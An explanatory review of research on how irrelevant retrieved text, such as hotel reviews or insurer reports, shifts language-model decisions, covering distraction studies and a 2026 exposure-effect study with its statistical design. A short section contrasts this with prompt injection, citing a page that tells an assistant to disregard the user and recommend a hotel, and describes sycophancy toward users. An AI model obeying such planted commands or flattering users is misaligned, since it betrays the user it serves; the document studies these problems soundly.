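# How irrelevant retrieved text changes language-model decisions

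## When is retrieved text irrelevant to a decision?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. Companies now connect these models to search engines and document stores so that an assistant can look up tonight's hotel prices or an employer's leave policy instead of relying on what it learned in training. These sources return what the user needs along with a lot of irrelevant text, such as opinions, anecdotes and reviews of things the user didn't ask about. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether such irrelevant text changes a model's answers.

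Incidental context is text in a model's input that gives no valid reason to change the model's decision. The main difficulty is judging whether a reason is valid, because that depends on what the user asked for, which a search engine can only roughly estimate.

### How retrieved text reaches the model

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a cheap hotel near a station. The model writes a search call, a short piece of structured text containing a query. Software outside the model runs the query and sends back pages or excerpts in a message called a tool response. The model then searches again or answers, based on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, its own search call and the tool response.

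Retrieval systems often choose documents by calculating how closely each one matches the question. In the kind of system that *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes, a neural network turns the question q and every document d in the collection into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A document's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's, s(q, d) = q · d, and the documents with the highest scores go to the model. The paper's collection held about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. A high score means that a passage resembles the question in subject and meaning, but the score doesn't measure whether the passage would help to answer it. In the paper's example, someone asks for the colour of Napoléon's horse, and a passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse closely matches the question without helping to answer it.

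Everything then goes into one sequence. Software cuts the instructions, the request and the pages into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and lays them end to end. Labels mark who sent which part, but the labels are tokens too. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it. For an answer y that consists of the tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, this gives

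P(y | input) = P(y1 | input) × P(y2 | input, y1) × P(y3 | input, y1, y2) × …

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the model's input as the retrieved passage followed by the question. The probability of an output is the product of its next-token probabilities. This setup doesn't separate relevant text from the rest, so each of those probabilities depends on every token of the passage, useful or not.

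A model can learn to let some tokens have almost no effect on its answer, and much of the time models do this well, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models raise the probability of a word merely because it has already appeared in the input, a tendency they named contextual entrainment. A model can also answer wrongly when the input contains the right sentence. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the document states that Han Solo won the spaceship Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian. Asked who owned the ship before Han Solo, the model answered "Han Solo".

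### What a decision criterion fixes

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives the example of a hotel search. The user wants the cheapest hotel with free cancellation within a ten-minute walk of a station. Hotel A meets every requirement. Hotel B is cheaper but does not offer free cancellation. One of the retrieved pages is a guest review that praises Hotel B's lobby.

The user has supplied a decision criterion, that is, a rule or factual standard that should determine the answer. Write R for the criterion, X_task for the facts of the task (here the prices, the walking distances and the cancellation terms) and g_R for the procedure that applies the criterion to the facts. The correct answer is then

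y* = g_R(X_task).

In the hotel case, y* is the cheapest hotel that is no more than ten minutes from the station and offers free cancellation. In an illustration with invented prices, Hotel A costs 140 euros and Hotel B costs 115. Hotel B doesn't offer free cancellation, so it is excluded before prices are compared, and y* is Hotel A. The result is the same for any prices at which Hotel B is cheaper.

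Adding the review to the model's input doesn't change any price, distance or cancellation term, and g_R still takes only X_task. The same procedure on the same facts gives the same result, almost by definition. So if a model picks Hotel A without the review and Hotel B with it, the change is an error, and we can establish this without debating what makes a good lobby.

The argument holds only if the added text leaves X_task unchanged. If the guest had also mentioned that the front desk refunded a cancelled booking in full, that remark would bear on the cancellation terms, and a careful assistant would check them. Relevance also depends on the criterion. The lobby would have been a good reason to choose Hotel B if the user had asked for a pleasant place to stay. Irrelevance is therefore a relation between a text, a criterion and a set of facts, and the same review can be incidental for one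 user and decisive for another. When two qualifying hotels cost the same, the rule selects both, and choosing between them by the lobby seems harmless.

Many decisions have no such rule. For example, a workshop may have good reasons either to inspect a shipment once more before it goes out or to send it as it is, and a report of trouble at another workshop might be a fair reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues grant that a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because outside information can give valid reasons to revise a decision. Without a criterion there is no y*, so an experiment can show that a choice changed but not that it changed for the worse.

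Praise for Hotel B's furniture doesn't justify choosing it, even though almost any text carries a little evidence. A hotel with a handsome lobby may be well run, and a well-run hotel may treat guests generously when their plans change. In a live search, the facts are themselves claims on web pages, and one page can make another more or less credible. But if the task gives the cancellation terms as settled, the praise adds no information about them. If the terms come from the hotel's own booking page, the praise is far too weak to outweigh them.

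### Relevant to the topic, irrelevant to the decision

The lobby review is relevant to the topic because it concerns a hotel on the shortlist, and any reasonable search engine would return it. It is irrelevant to the decision because the criterion doesn't involve lobbies. Text can also be relevant to the decision but not to the topic. A council notice about a closed footbridge doesn't mention hotels, yet the closure might put Hotel A fifteen minutes from the station. A retriever that scores text by its resemblance to the question measures relevance to the topic, while the user needs text that is relevant to the decision. Better retrieval narrows this gap but cannot close it as long as useful and useless sentences appear on the same page.

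Much of the research has called text "irrelevant" if it lacks the information needed to answer the question. Niu and colleagues object that this groups together very different kinds of text. Under this definition, four possible additions to the incomplete sentence "Greece is located on the continent of" are equally irrelevant: that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, that Greece is in Asia, and the nonsense sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously". The third is a false statement about Greece and the fourth hardly means anything, so there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

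In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later divided context more finely, into five kinds, which they illustrate with one incomplete sentence, "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind of context | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | The correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
| Counterfactual | A wrong answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
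| Related | The same sort of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated field | "Computers are useful." |
| Random | A stray word or string | "Calculator." |

Golden and counterfactual context both state an answer to the question, so a model has to either accept or reject it. The sentences about Paris, computers and calculators give no reason to answer anything but Berlin, so they are incidental context in this task. Incidental context can sometimes help. Niu and colleagues gave a small open model the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia and the Russian language before the prompt, the model switched to "Spanish". The added sentence contained no fact about Argentina, but it showed that the answer should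 be the name of a language.

The lobby review does not fit well in any row of the table. It names one of the options, as a counterfactual sentence does, but it may be entirely true and it proposes no answer. The five kinds come from factual questions with one-word answers. When a decision involves options with many attributes, text can also be irrelevant because it describes those options but covers only attributes that don't matter to the decision.

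### Neighbouring problems

Incidental context differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or document in the hope that a model will obey it. A page that tells an assistant to disregard the user and recommend Hotel B is an injection. Developers train models to rank instructions from developers and users above commands in retrieved text, which helps when instructions conflict, but the lobby review contains no instruction. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model can keep to the user's task and the required answer format and still favour a different answer because of other text in the input. They call this passive exposure, meaning that the text is present but nobody has asked the model to endorse, reject or use it. The definition doesn't depend on the author's motives. If a hotel planted flattering reviews for assistants to find, they would still be incidental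 context as long as they contained no command and no claim about price, distance or cancellation.

False documents raise a different problem. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou collected 1,294 questions, each with a document that contained the answer, and then falsified the documents, for instance by multiplying a drug dose by ten. When the document was wrong and the model would have answered correctly without it, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3% of the time. These are bad errors, but with the document in front of them, the models at least had a reason to make them. The models also adopted the false value less often the further it was from their own answer, roughly as someone weighing evidence would. Checking plausibility in this way would not protect them against the lobby review, because nothing in the review is implausible.

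In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results, advised people to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Zheng and colleagues trace the advice to a sarcastic forum post. The post was a false document rather than an irrelevant one, because it addressed the question and would have been golden context if it had been sincere and correct. Better judgement of the source would have prevented the mistake, but it would not help with the lobby review, which gives no reason to book Hotel B even if it comes from an honest guest with excellent taste.

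Sycophancy is a model's tendency to drift towards the views its user has expressed. If a user writes "I think it's Munich, but please check", a model rewarded in training for pleasing people may answer "Munich" to agree with the user. Retrieved text usually comes from strangers who will never see the conversation, so if a hotel guest's opinion in that text changes the model's choice, deference to the user cannot be the explanation.

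### A short history: distraction studies from 2023 to 2025

The first experiments on how irrelevant text affects large language models measured accuracy on questions with known answers. The models they tested are now several generations old, and the reported percentages apply only to those models.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to school arithmetic problems that did not affect the solution. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age (24). The added sentence, placed just before the question, compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's. The researchers generated 58,052 variants from 100 base problems in this way and tested a sample of 4,000, mainly on OpenAI's code-davinci-002. When the prompt included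 a worked example with its steps written out, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the variants. In another problem, a woman buys soap that lasts two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The soap costs 48 dollars a year, but three ways of prompting the model produced answers of 96, 960 and 192.

Their most quoted result is that, with any of the basic prompting methods, the model solved at most 18% of the base problems under every variant in the sample. This is a strict test, because the sample held about forty variants of each base problem. A model that got each variant right 95% of the time, independently, would pass all forty only about 13% of the time. The researchers had also picked base problems that at least one of their methods could solve, so accuracy was bound to start high. Comparing results by the topic of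 the added sentence is more informative. With the same worked-example prompt, accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off the topic of the problem and 63.1% when it was on topic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, later built arithmetic problems from symbolic graphs, which gave them exact control over the distracting material. They found that this material affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the calculations.

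Yoran and colleagues tested the effect of retrieved text on Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The model answered five sets of factual and reasoning questions with no retrieved text, with the top Google result, and with a random passage retrieved for another question. The top result helped on three sets and hurt on two, while the random passages lowered accuracy by more than ten points on average. For example, when asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, the model named the right actor on its own. It answered wrongly after it received a passage about an actor whose own first name is Jason and who played a character called Cooper. The model seems to have copied from the passage here, as it often did, but a passage can also cause an error without containing the wrong answer. When the researchers examined errors on one question set by hand, the wrong answer appeared in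 the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked search results and 37% with random passages.

In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether irrelevant text misleads a model more when it is closer to the question. They first recorded the model's answer without added text, for example that the basketball player Julius Erving was born in New York City. Then they added one of three texts. An unrelated text was about another man with ties to Baltimore. A partially related text joined a passage about Erving to a description of Baltimore. A related text described a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore, without mentioning his birth. ("Related" here means about the same person, whereas in the five-way table it means the same sort of fact about something else.) On one large question set, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the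 misleading answer in 5.5% of cases with unrelated text, 10.0% with partially related text and 22.5% with related text.

That progression changes if one counts lost answers as well as wrong ones. The model could also choose "I'm not sure", and with unrelated text GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 72.3% of the time on questions it had already answered unaided, so by this count unrelated text did the most damage. In a harder test with several texts at once, the model was misled in 5.5% of cases when it saw a list of options and in 2.7% when it answered freely, so part of the effect probably came from listing the wrong answer as an option. Still, in both this study and the arithmetic one, text on the same topic misled models more than text on another topic, and retrievers are built to find text on the same topic.

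In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) used prompts that have no correct answer. When given "He likes yellow. He works as a", for example, GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They called this semantic leakage, where the meaning of one word unduly influences text that should be unrelated to it. For each of 109 prompts, they compared the model's continuations with and without the extra detail, and counted how often the continuation with the detail was closer in meaning to that detail. Chance would give 50%. All 13 models scored higher, between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the similarity measure. Llama models with additional training to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without it.

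It can be reasonable for a model to answer "school bus driver" when it is told that a man likes yellow and asked about his job. People who include such a detail usually mean something by it, so a model trained on human writing has good grounds to treat it as a hint. The same goes for a sentence in a school problem, where pupils learn that every number is there for a purpose. Gonen and colleagues say that leakage is not necessarily good or bad. This reasoning is much weaker for search results, because nobody put the lobby review on the page as a hint about cancellation terms.

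Later work studied choices between options instead of accuracy on questions with known answers. A model's choice can change even when its reply contains no false statement, and a user who receives only the name of a hotel is unlikely to notice. Zheng and colleagues look for such changes by presenting the same choice with and without the added text.

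## How is the stability of a decision measured?

In experiments published in September 2026, Zheng and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option with and without an added passage. If incidental context doesn't affect the model, it should choose each option about as often in both cases. But the order of the options, the punctuation of the labels and chance also affect the choice, so much of the design serves to separate their effects from that of the passage.

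### One trial, step by step

In one task, a fictional arts centre has eighty sets of greeting cards to fold and a new way of folding them. The model must choose between trying the method on ten sets first and using it on all eighty at once.

The conversation opens with a standing instruction to follow the user's message and answer only in the required format. A user message then asks the model to read an external document and quotes the passage in full. For the greeting-card task, the passage is a report of a few hundred words from an invented insurer about manufacturers, repair depots and workshops that changed their routine procedures. In the negative version, several procedures worked at first but failed over longer runs, while in the positive version most kept working. Neither version mentions greeting cards or the arts centre. A second user message presents the task with its two options,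 and the model answers (A) or (B).

The no-context condition omits the entire message containing the passage and keeps everything else the same. Each trial runs in a separate conversation, so no earlier passage or answer can influence it. Because the conditions differ only in that message, any difference in choices beyond chance must come from adding it.

Zheng and colleagues built four sets of tasks:

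- **Caution:** 24 everyday decisions in organisations, each between a more and a less cautious action, with one negative and one positive passage about events elsewhere.
- **Opinions:** 15 fictional decisions about buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work, with real Reddit comments that favour one side.
- **Products:** 24 choices between two fictional products, where the cheapest one that meets every requirement is correct, with reviews of such things as packaging and customer service.
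- **False claims:** nine false and nine true statements about wind energy, which the model accepts or rejects after a passage about something else, such as a sawmill conveyor.

Five open-weight models did all four sets: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Three closed-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did only the caution tasks. The paper therefore has no results on whether irrelevant reviews make a closed-weight model choose the wrong product.

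### Why the options change places

Averaging over both orders of the options keeps a bias toward one label from looking like a change in caution. For example, a model might tend to answer (A) when it is unsure. Without a passage, it chooses the cautious action half the time. A long passage confuses it, and it answers (A) in 90% of trials, whatever (A) stands for. If the cautious action is always option (A), cautious choices rise from 50% to 90%, and the passage seems to have made the model much more cautious. With the options swapped, cautious choices fall to 10%. The average over both orders is 50%, the same as without the passage, which correctly reflects that the passage didn't change how cautious the model is.

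Language models can favor an option because of its label or position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites earlier work that found a preference for "A" across 43 models, and an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose a single slot up to 91.67% of the time. Telling a model that the options were in random order did not remove the preference. Researchers can correct for it mathematically if they know the probability the model assigns to each label, but companies that sell access to models rarely reveal those probabilities. For most closed-weight models, the practical remedy is to present the options in every order and average the results.

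Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out exactly how a preference for a letter affects the totals. Their result needs a set of orderings in which every option appears equally often in every position. With two options, the original order and its reverse are enough. If the model keeps to the same option in both orders, it answers (A) once and (B) once, so that question cannot tilt the totals. If it answers (A) both times, it looks consistent but has chosen a different option each time. The unevenness of the letters, measured as the standard deviation of their shares, is then

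unevenness overall = share of questions whose chosen option changes × unevenness among those questions.

Suppose a model chooses the same option in both orders on 80% of questions, and answers (A) in both orders on the other 20%, so that its choice changes with the order. Overall, it answers (A) 60% of the time and (B) 40%, and these two shares have a standard deviation of 0.1. On the questions where its choice changes, the shares are 100% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying this by the fraction of questions where the choice changes gives the overall standard deviation (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

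Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and found that reordering mostly changed answers when the model's top two options were close in probability. The caution tasks have no correct answer and probably include many such close calls, so using a single order would be especially risky there.

A strong preference for one label can hide some of a passage's influence even when the options are tested in both orders. If a model answers (A) in every trial, with or without the passage, the measured effect is zero because the model ignores the options altogether.

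### Why there are six prompt formats

The wording around a question can also affect the answer. Zheng and colleagues write the labels as either A and B or (A) and (B). They also either omit the instruction to answer only with a label, put it at the end of the question, or put it in the standing instruction at the start. Together, these variations give six formats. With 24 tasks, two orders and ten answers to each prompt, each model makes 24 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 2,880 choices per condition. Claude made 2,760 because the researchers left out one task affected by Anthropic's safety filter.

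### Two ways to read a choice

For the caution tasks, the researchers draw ten answers to each prompt and count how many are less cautious. They restrict open-weight models to the strings "(A)" and "(B)", so each draw follows the model's own probabilities for those two answers. Closed-weight models answer through structured outputs, a setting in the developer's service that limits replies to a template, here a single field that can hold only (A) or (B).

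For the main results on opinions, products and false claims, the researchers calculate the choice directly from the model's probabilities. Write ℓ for the log-likelihood of an answer string, that is, the logarithm of the product of its next-token probabilities. The normalised probability of choosing (A) is

q(A) = exp ℓ(A) / [exp ℓ(A) + exp ℓ(B)].

q(A) is the probability of the string "(A)" divided by the combined probability of "(A)" and "(B)". If a model gives "(A)" a probability of 6% and "(B)" a probability of 2%, then q(A) = 6/8 = 75%. The other 92%, which might belong to replies that begin "I would" or "It depends", does not affect q(A).

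Using probabilities removes the noise from drawing answers at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for tests in which the model doesn't reason in writing first. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Using probabilities then reduces the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with drawing one answer per question. Drawing ten answers per question achieves most of that benefit, with a reduction of 60% by his formula.

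However, these probabilities may not match what the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, in models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of a reply's first token often disagreed with the full written answer. The first-token method was also more sensitive to the prompt format and more biased towards particular labels. Zheng and colleagues score the complete label, not only its first token, but they still don't observe what a model would say if it could answer freely.

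### Calculating the exposure effect

The exposure effect is the choice rate with the passage minus the rate without it:

Δ = 100 × (rate with the passage − rate in the no-context condition).

Suppose a model does the greeting-card task ten times in each condition. It chooses to fold all eighty sets in 5 trials without the passage and in 1 trial with the negative version. The effect is 100 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −40 percentage points. The minus sign means the model became more cautious, because the rate here counts less cautious choices.

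The researchers calculate this difference for the same model, task, format and order, then average the differences with equal weight. The starting rate limits how large an effect can be, which matters when comparing effects. In the example, the rate started at 50%, so the effect could not have been below −50 points. Similarly, a model that almost always chooses caution without the passage can become only slightly more cautious. The average can also be near zero if a passage moves some choices up and others down, which is why other measures, such as instability (INS) and worst-tail degradation (WTD), are based on changes in individual questions.

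Matching also makes the estimate more precise. Some tasks invite caution whatever the model has just read, and subtracting within each task removes that difference between tasks. For choice rates a and b in the two conditions,

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

The more closely the two rates rise and fall together from task to task, the less the difference between them varies. If the rates vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, matching halves the variance of the difference.

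### Why the researchers resample tasks

The 2,880 choices cover only 24 tasks, with 120 choices on each. If a model consistently makes the same choice about greeting cards, repeating the task 120 times gives very little information about how it would decide other matters.

The open-weight models make the less cautious choice about 43% of the time without a passage. If all 2,880 choices were independent, the standard error of that rate for one model would be about 0.9 percentage points. If a model always gave the same answer to a given task, there would be only 24 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 10 points. The correct value lies between the two, so treating every answer as independent understates the standard error.

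The researchers therefore use a bootstrap that resamples tasks. They draw 24 tasks at random with replacement from the original 24, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and average the effects over the drawn tasks. They repeat this 20,000 times and use the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. All the answers to a task stay together, including those from different formats and orders. For the false claims, they first draw groups of claims and then passages within each group.

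Other evaluation researchers follow the same principle. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups when a test includes repeated answers to one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of one question, which resemble Zheng and colleagues' six formats. Miller found that accounting for grouping roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

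*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise that arises when a model gives different answers to the same question from the noise that arises from the choice of questions. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the first kind. That kind was usually larger when Wang compared pairs of models on standard tests, so extra answers were worth collecting. Zheng and colleagues already had 120 answers to each of their 24 tasks, so they would probably learn more from a 25th task than from a 121st answer.

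To test whether an effect could be due to chance, the researchers recalculate the total of the 24 task differences under every possible combination of plus and minus signs, about 16.8 million in all. If the passage had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the observed total would be typical of these recalculated totals. They then apply Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests in a group grows. However, they defined the groups retrospectively, so results close to the usual 5% threshold warrant some caution.

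The intervals treat the tasks as independent, which is only roughly true. The 24 product tasks come from eight categories with three tasks each, and the arts centre appears in several caution tasks. The intervals also treat the six formats as fixed, so they estimate how the effect might vary with other tasks of the same kind, but not with a seventh format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead treats prompt wordings as a sample from all the wordings that researchers might have used, so its error bars cover new ones. This makes little difference on the knowledge test MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score and wording accounted for less than 3%. Format has a much larger influence in the caution tasks.

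### What neutral passages control for

Comparison with the no-context condition measures the effect of adding the message, but some of that effect may have nothing to do with what the passage says. The message makes the input longer, and it may introduce a topic without recommending anything. To check for this, Zheng and colleagues also gave the models neutral Reddit comments before the opinion tasks. On-topic comments discuss the same subject as the task without taking a side. For example, one explains the difference between an apartment and a condominium before a question about buying or renting. Off-topic comments cover subjects such as baking, embroidery and astronomy.

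The off-topic passages control for the presence of added text, and the on-topic ones also control for its subject. If praise for renting shifts a model's decision much more than a definition of "condominium" does, the opinion itself probably influences the decision.

Neutral passages moved average preferences by less than three points from the no-context condition in the housing and energy tasks. In the work tasks, on-topic neutral passages raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points and off-topic ones by 1.7, though both intervals include zero, so these increases may be due to chance. The choice of neutral passage still affects the results. Using the on-topic passages as the reference instead of the off-topic ones makes the estimated effect of an opinion favouring remote work about six points smaller and that of an opinion favouring the office about six points larger, even though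 the models' answers after reading the opinions are the same.

Neutral text contributed more in a similar experiment. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed morally irrelevant text before dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask who is at fault in a dispute. With negative text, the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT judged everyone at fault 7.10 percentage points more often than with no text, but only 4.45 points more often than with neutral text. Neutral text alone therefore raised the rate by 2.65 points, more than a third of the increase measured against no text.

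Zheng and colleagues report no neutral passages for the other three sets. In the caution tasks, the negative and positive versions of each passage partly make up for this. If any long report made models more careful, both versions would push choices in the same direction. On average they push in opposite directions, so the presence of a report alone cannot explain both effects. A general drift towards or away from caution could still make one effect look larger and the other smaller.

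### How much the format matters

The average change in the rate of less cautious choices across the five open-weight models has the same direction in all six formats, but its size varies widely. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Instruction to answer only with a label | Labels in the question | Negative passages | Positive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
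| Absent | A/B | −8.5 (−19.0 to 1.5) | +14.8 (6.7 to 23.4) |
| Absent | (A)/(B) | −10.2 (−20.4 to −0.3) | +21.4 (11.8 to 31.5) |
| In the question | A/B | −16.0 (−25.2 to −6.9) | +19.5 (11.1 to 28.5) |
| In the question | (A)/(B) | −24.4 (−36.5 to −12.3) | +25.4 (14.5 to 37.3) |
| In the standing instruction | A/B | −10.0 (−19.4 to −0.8) | +20.0 (13.1 to 27.5) |
| In the standing instruction | (A)/(B) | −15.4 (−28.5 to −2.2) | +28.1 (16.2 to 40.5) |

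A study using only the first format would have found a negative effect of about 8 points, which might be chance. With the fourth format, the same models and passages give a clear effect of about 24 points. Moving the answer-only instruction from the question to the standing instruction reduces the negative effect by about 7.5 points on average. Swapping the order of the options also changes the size of both effects. Gemma's average response to negative passages reverses direction between some formats, but the three closed-weight models, each averaged over its tasks, keep the expected direction in every format.

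In every matching pair of rows, the effects are larger with bracketed labels than with plain letters. One possible reason is that the researchers always measure the answers "(A)" and "(B)", even when the question shows plain letters. The open-weight models then have to answer with a string that the question did not use, which may make their choices less clear.

Earlier work gives reason to suspect the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 by likelihood on a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Gemma-2 mostly knew the correct answers to those questions, so its answers would be steadier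 than in a choice between two defensible actions. Still, some of the variation in the table may come from how the researchers extract choices, and a test with free written answers would help show how much.

### Limits of the design

Each trial is a short exchange in which a single passage appears directly before the task. An assistant that searches the web may instead read twenty pages, summarise them and make several smaller decisions before it answers. Zheng and colleagues say that an effect could persist, grow, weaken or disappear during these steps, and their main experiments cannot show which happens. Those experiments also place the passage in a user message, whereas search results usually arrive in a tool response. The researchers tested tool responses separately.

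The models must choose between two options. They cannot decline, ask for more information or propose a small trial first. In Wu and colleagues' earlier experiment, when the added text was unrelated to the question, most of the answers that changed became "I'm not sure". A forced choice may make some of that uncertainty look like a preference.

The request to read the document may itself influence the model's decision. It doesn't tell the model to use the document, but someone who is given a document and then a question may reasonably assume the two are related. The false-claims set omits this request. The standing instruction also describes the exchange as a controlled evaluation, which few real users would do.

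The opinion set uses text that people wrote for other people. In the other three sets, GPT-5.6 wrote the passages to the researchers' specifications, which made it easier to closely match the negative and positive versions. The caution reports therefore share a smooth institutional style, while ordinary search results are messier. Two of the three closed-weight models are versions of GPT-5.6, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model responds differently to text from its own family.

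The closed-weight models had reasoning switched off and could write at most 32 tokens, so the main results may not apply to the same models when they reason before answering. The answer template is probably a smaller concern, because *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured output lowered accuracy in most of the open-weight cases it tested but caused almost no loss in recent closed-weight models. However, it measured accuracy on reasoning and writing tasks, and a template could still change a close choice between two reasonable actions. Open-weight and closed-weight models also answered through different interfaces, so a difference in effect size between the two groups may be partly due to the method.

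## How far do choices move when no answer is uniquely right?

The arts centre in the greeting-card task can try its new folding method on ten sets or use it on all eighty. A trial guards against folding all eighty badly, but skipping it saves time. The other 23 caution tasks offer the same kind of choice, such as whether to ask for a second proofread of a caption sheet or publish it after the first. Both answers are defensible in each task, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake.

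### What the two reports tell the model

The negative and positive versions of the insurer's report open with the same paragraph about changes to tooling, software settings, cleaning cycles and materials handling. In the negative version, alignment then drifts, heat builds up, and small timing errors appear that nobody could have seen at the start of a shift. The first items at one workshop in this version meet the quality criteria, but a recurring defect affects many later ones before staff recognise the pattern. In the positive version, a workshop adopts a new method in the same way and finishes the run without a recurring defect.

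Heat and machine alignment have little to do with folding cards, but one passage in each report comes close to the question. In the negative version, the insurer reports that incidents cost less where organisations limited their first use of an unfamiliar procedure until they could see how it performed when repeated. In the positive version, it reports that such limits did not clearly reduce costs. A reader could take either passage as advice on whether to start with ten sets.

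Both versions also include warnings against that reading. They state that the records cover many unrelated processes, are not recommendations for any particular workplace, and do not establish conditions outside the sampled sector. The negative version adds that insured losses are overrepresented in the records. Zheng and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.6, which wrote the reports, to acknowledge such limits and not to connect the account with the reader's current decision.

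### Results for eight models

The table shows how often each model made less cautious choices without a report and how many percentage points that rate changed after each version of the report, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Rate without a report (%) | Change after negative reports | Change after positive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9 | −0.1 (−8.9 to 10.0) | +19.0 (8.4 to 30.1) |
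| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7 | −5.0 (−14.8 to 4.4) | +24.2 (16.8 to 31.9) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6 | −14.9 (−28.0 to −2.4) | +24.6 (14.4 to 35.2) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2 | −31.4 (−44.3 to −19.3) | +13.7 (−0.5 to 28.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9 | −19.1 (−31.0 to −7.7) | +26.3 (14.1 to 39.4) |
| **Closed-weight** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | −49.9 (−65.3 to −34.1) | +17.0 (0.6 to 33.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7 | −36.0 (−55.2 to −16.7) | +36.0 (19.4 to 53.1) |
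| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8 | −40.1 (−57.3 to −23.2) | +42.0 (26.8 to 57.6) |
| **All eight** | 43.4 | −24.6 (−35.7 to −13.5) | +25.3 (16.7 to 34.6) |

GPT-5.6 Sol shifted the most. Without a report, it made the less cautious choice 50.45% of the time, so it had no overall leaning. After the negative reports, that rate fell to about 0.5%, or 15 choices out of 2,880. Claude Opus 4.7 made the less cautious choice 40.8% of the time without a report, 0.7% after the negative reports and 82.7% after the positive ones. By contrast, the negative reports had almost no average effect on Gemma 4 E4B, although the positive ones moved its rate by 19 points.

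Thirteen of the sixteen intervals exclude zero. The exceptions are the negative effects for Gemma and Mistral and the positive effect for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so not every open-weight model showed a clear effect in both directions.

Zheng and colleagues found that every model mostly chose caution after the negative reports and the bolder action after the positive ones. But seven of the eight models already mostly chose caution with no report, so only the positive reports reversed their majority choice.

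### Why the closed-weight models moved further

On average across the table's rows, the five open-weight models moved by −14.1 points after the negative reports and +21.5 after the positive ones. The three closed-weight models moved by −42.0 and +31.7 points, respectively.

The two groups started with similar rates of less cautious choices, 42.7% for the open-weight models and 44.6% for the closed-weight ones, so the starting rates do not explain this gap. The negative reports cut those choices by about a third in the open-weight group and by 94% in the closed-weight group. The rates had more room to rise than to fall, and the positive reports produced 38% of the possible increase in the open-weight group and 57% in the closed-weight group.

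Chance is not a very good explanation either. If we average the size of each model's two effects, the three closed-weight models have the largest averages. There are 56 ways to pick three models out of eight, so a random labelling would produce this result about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, though, and two of the three are versions of GPT-5.6. The order also changes for good news alone, where GPT-5.6 Sol moved less than four of the five open-weight models.

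Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with whether the weights are public. The open-weight group includes models from 2024 and 2025, while the closed-weight models are all from 2026. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, is also recent, but it is small. The groups also answered through different interfaces. Prompt format alone nearly tripled the open-weight group's average response to negative reports, so differences in method could account for part of the gap.

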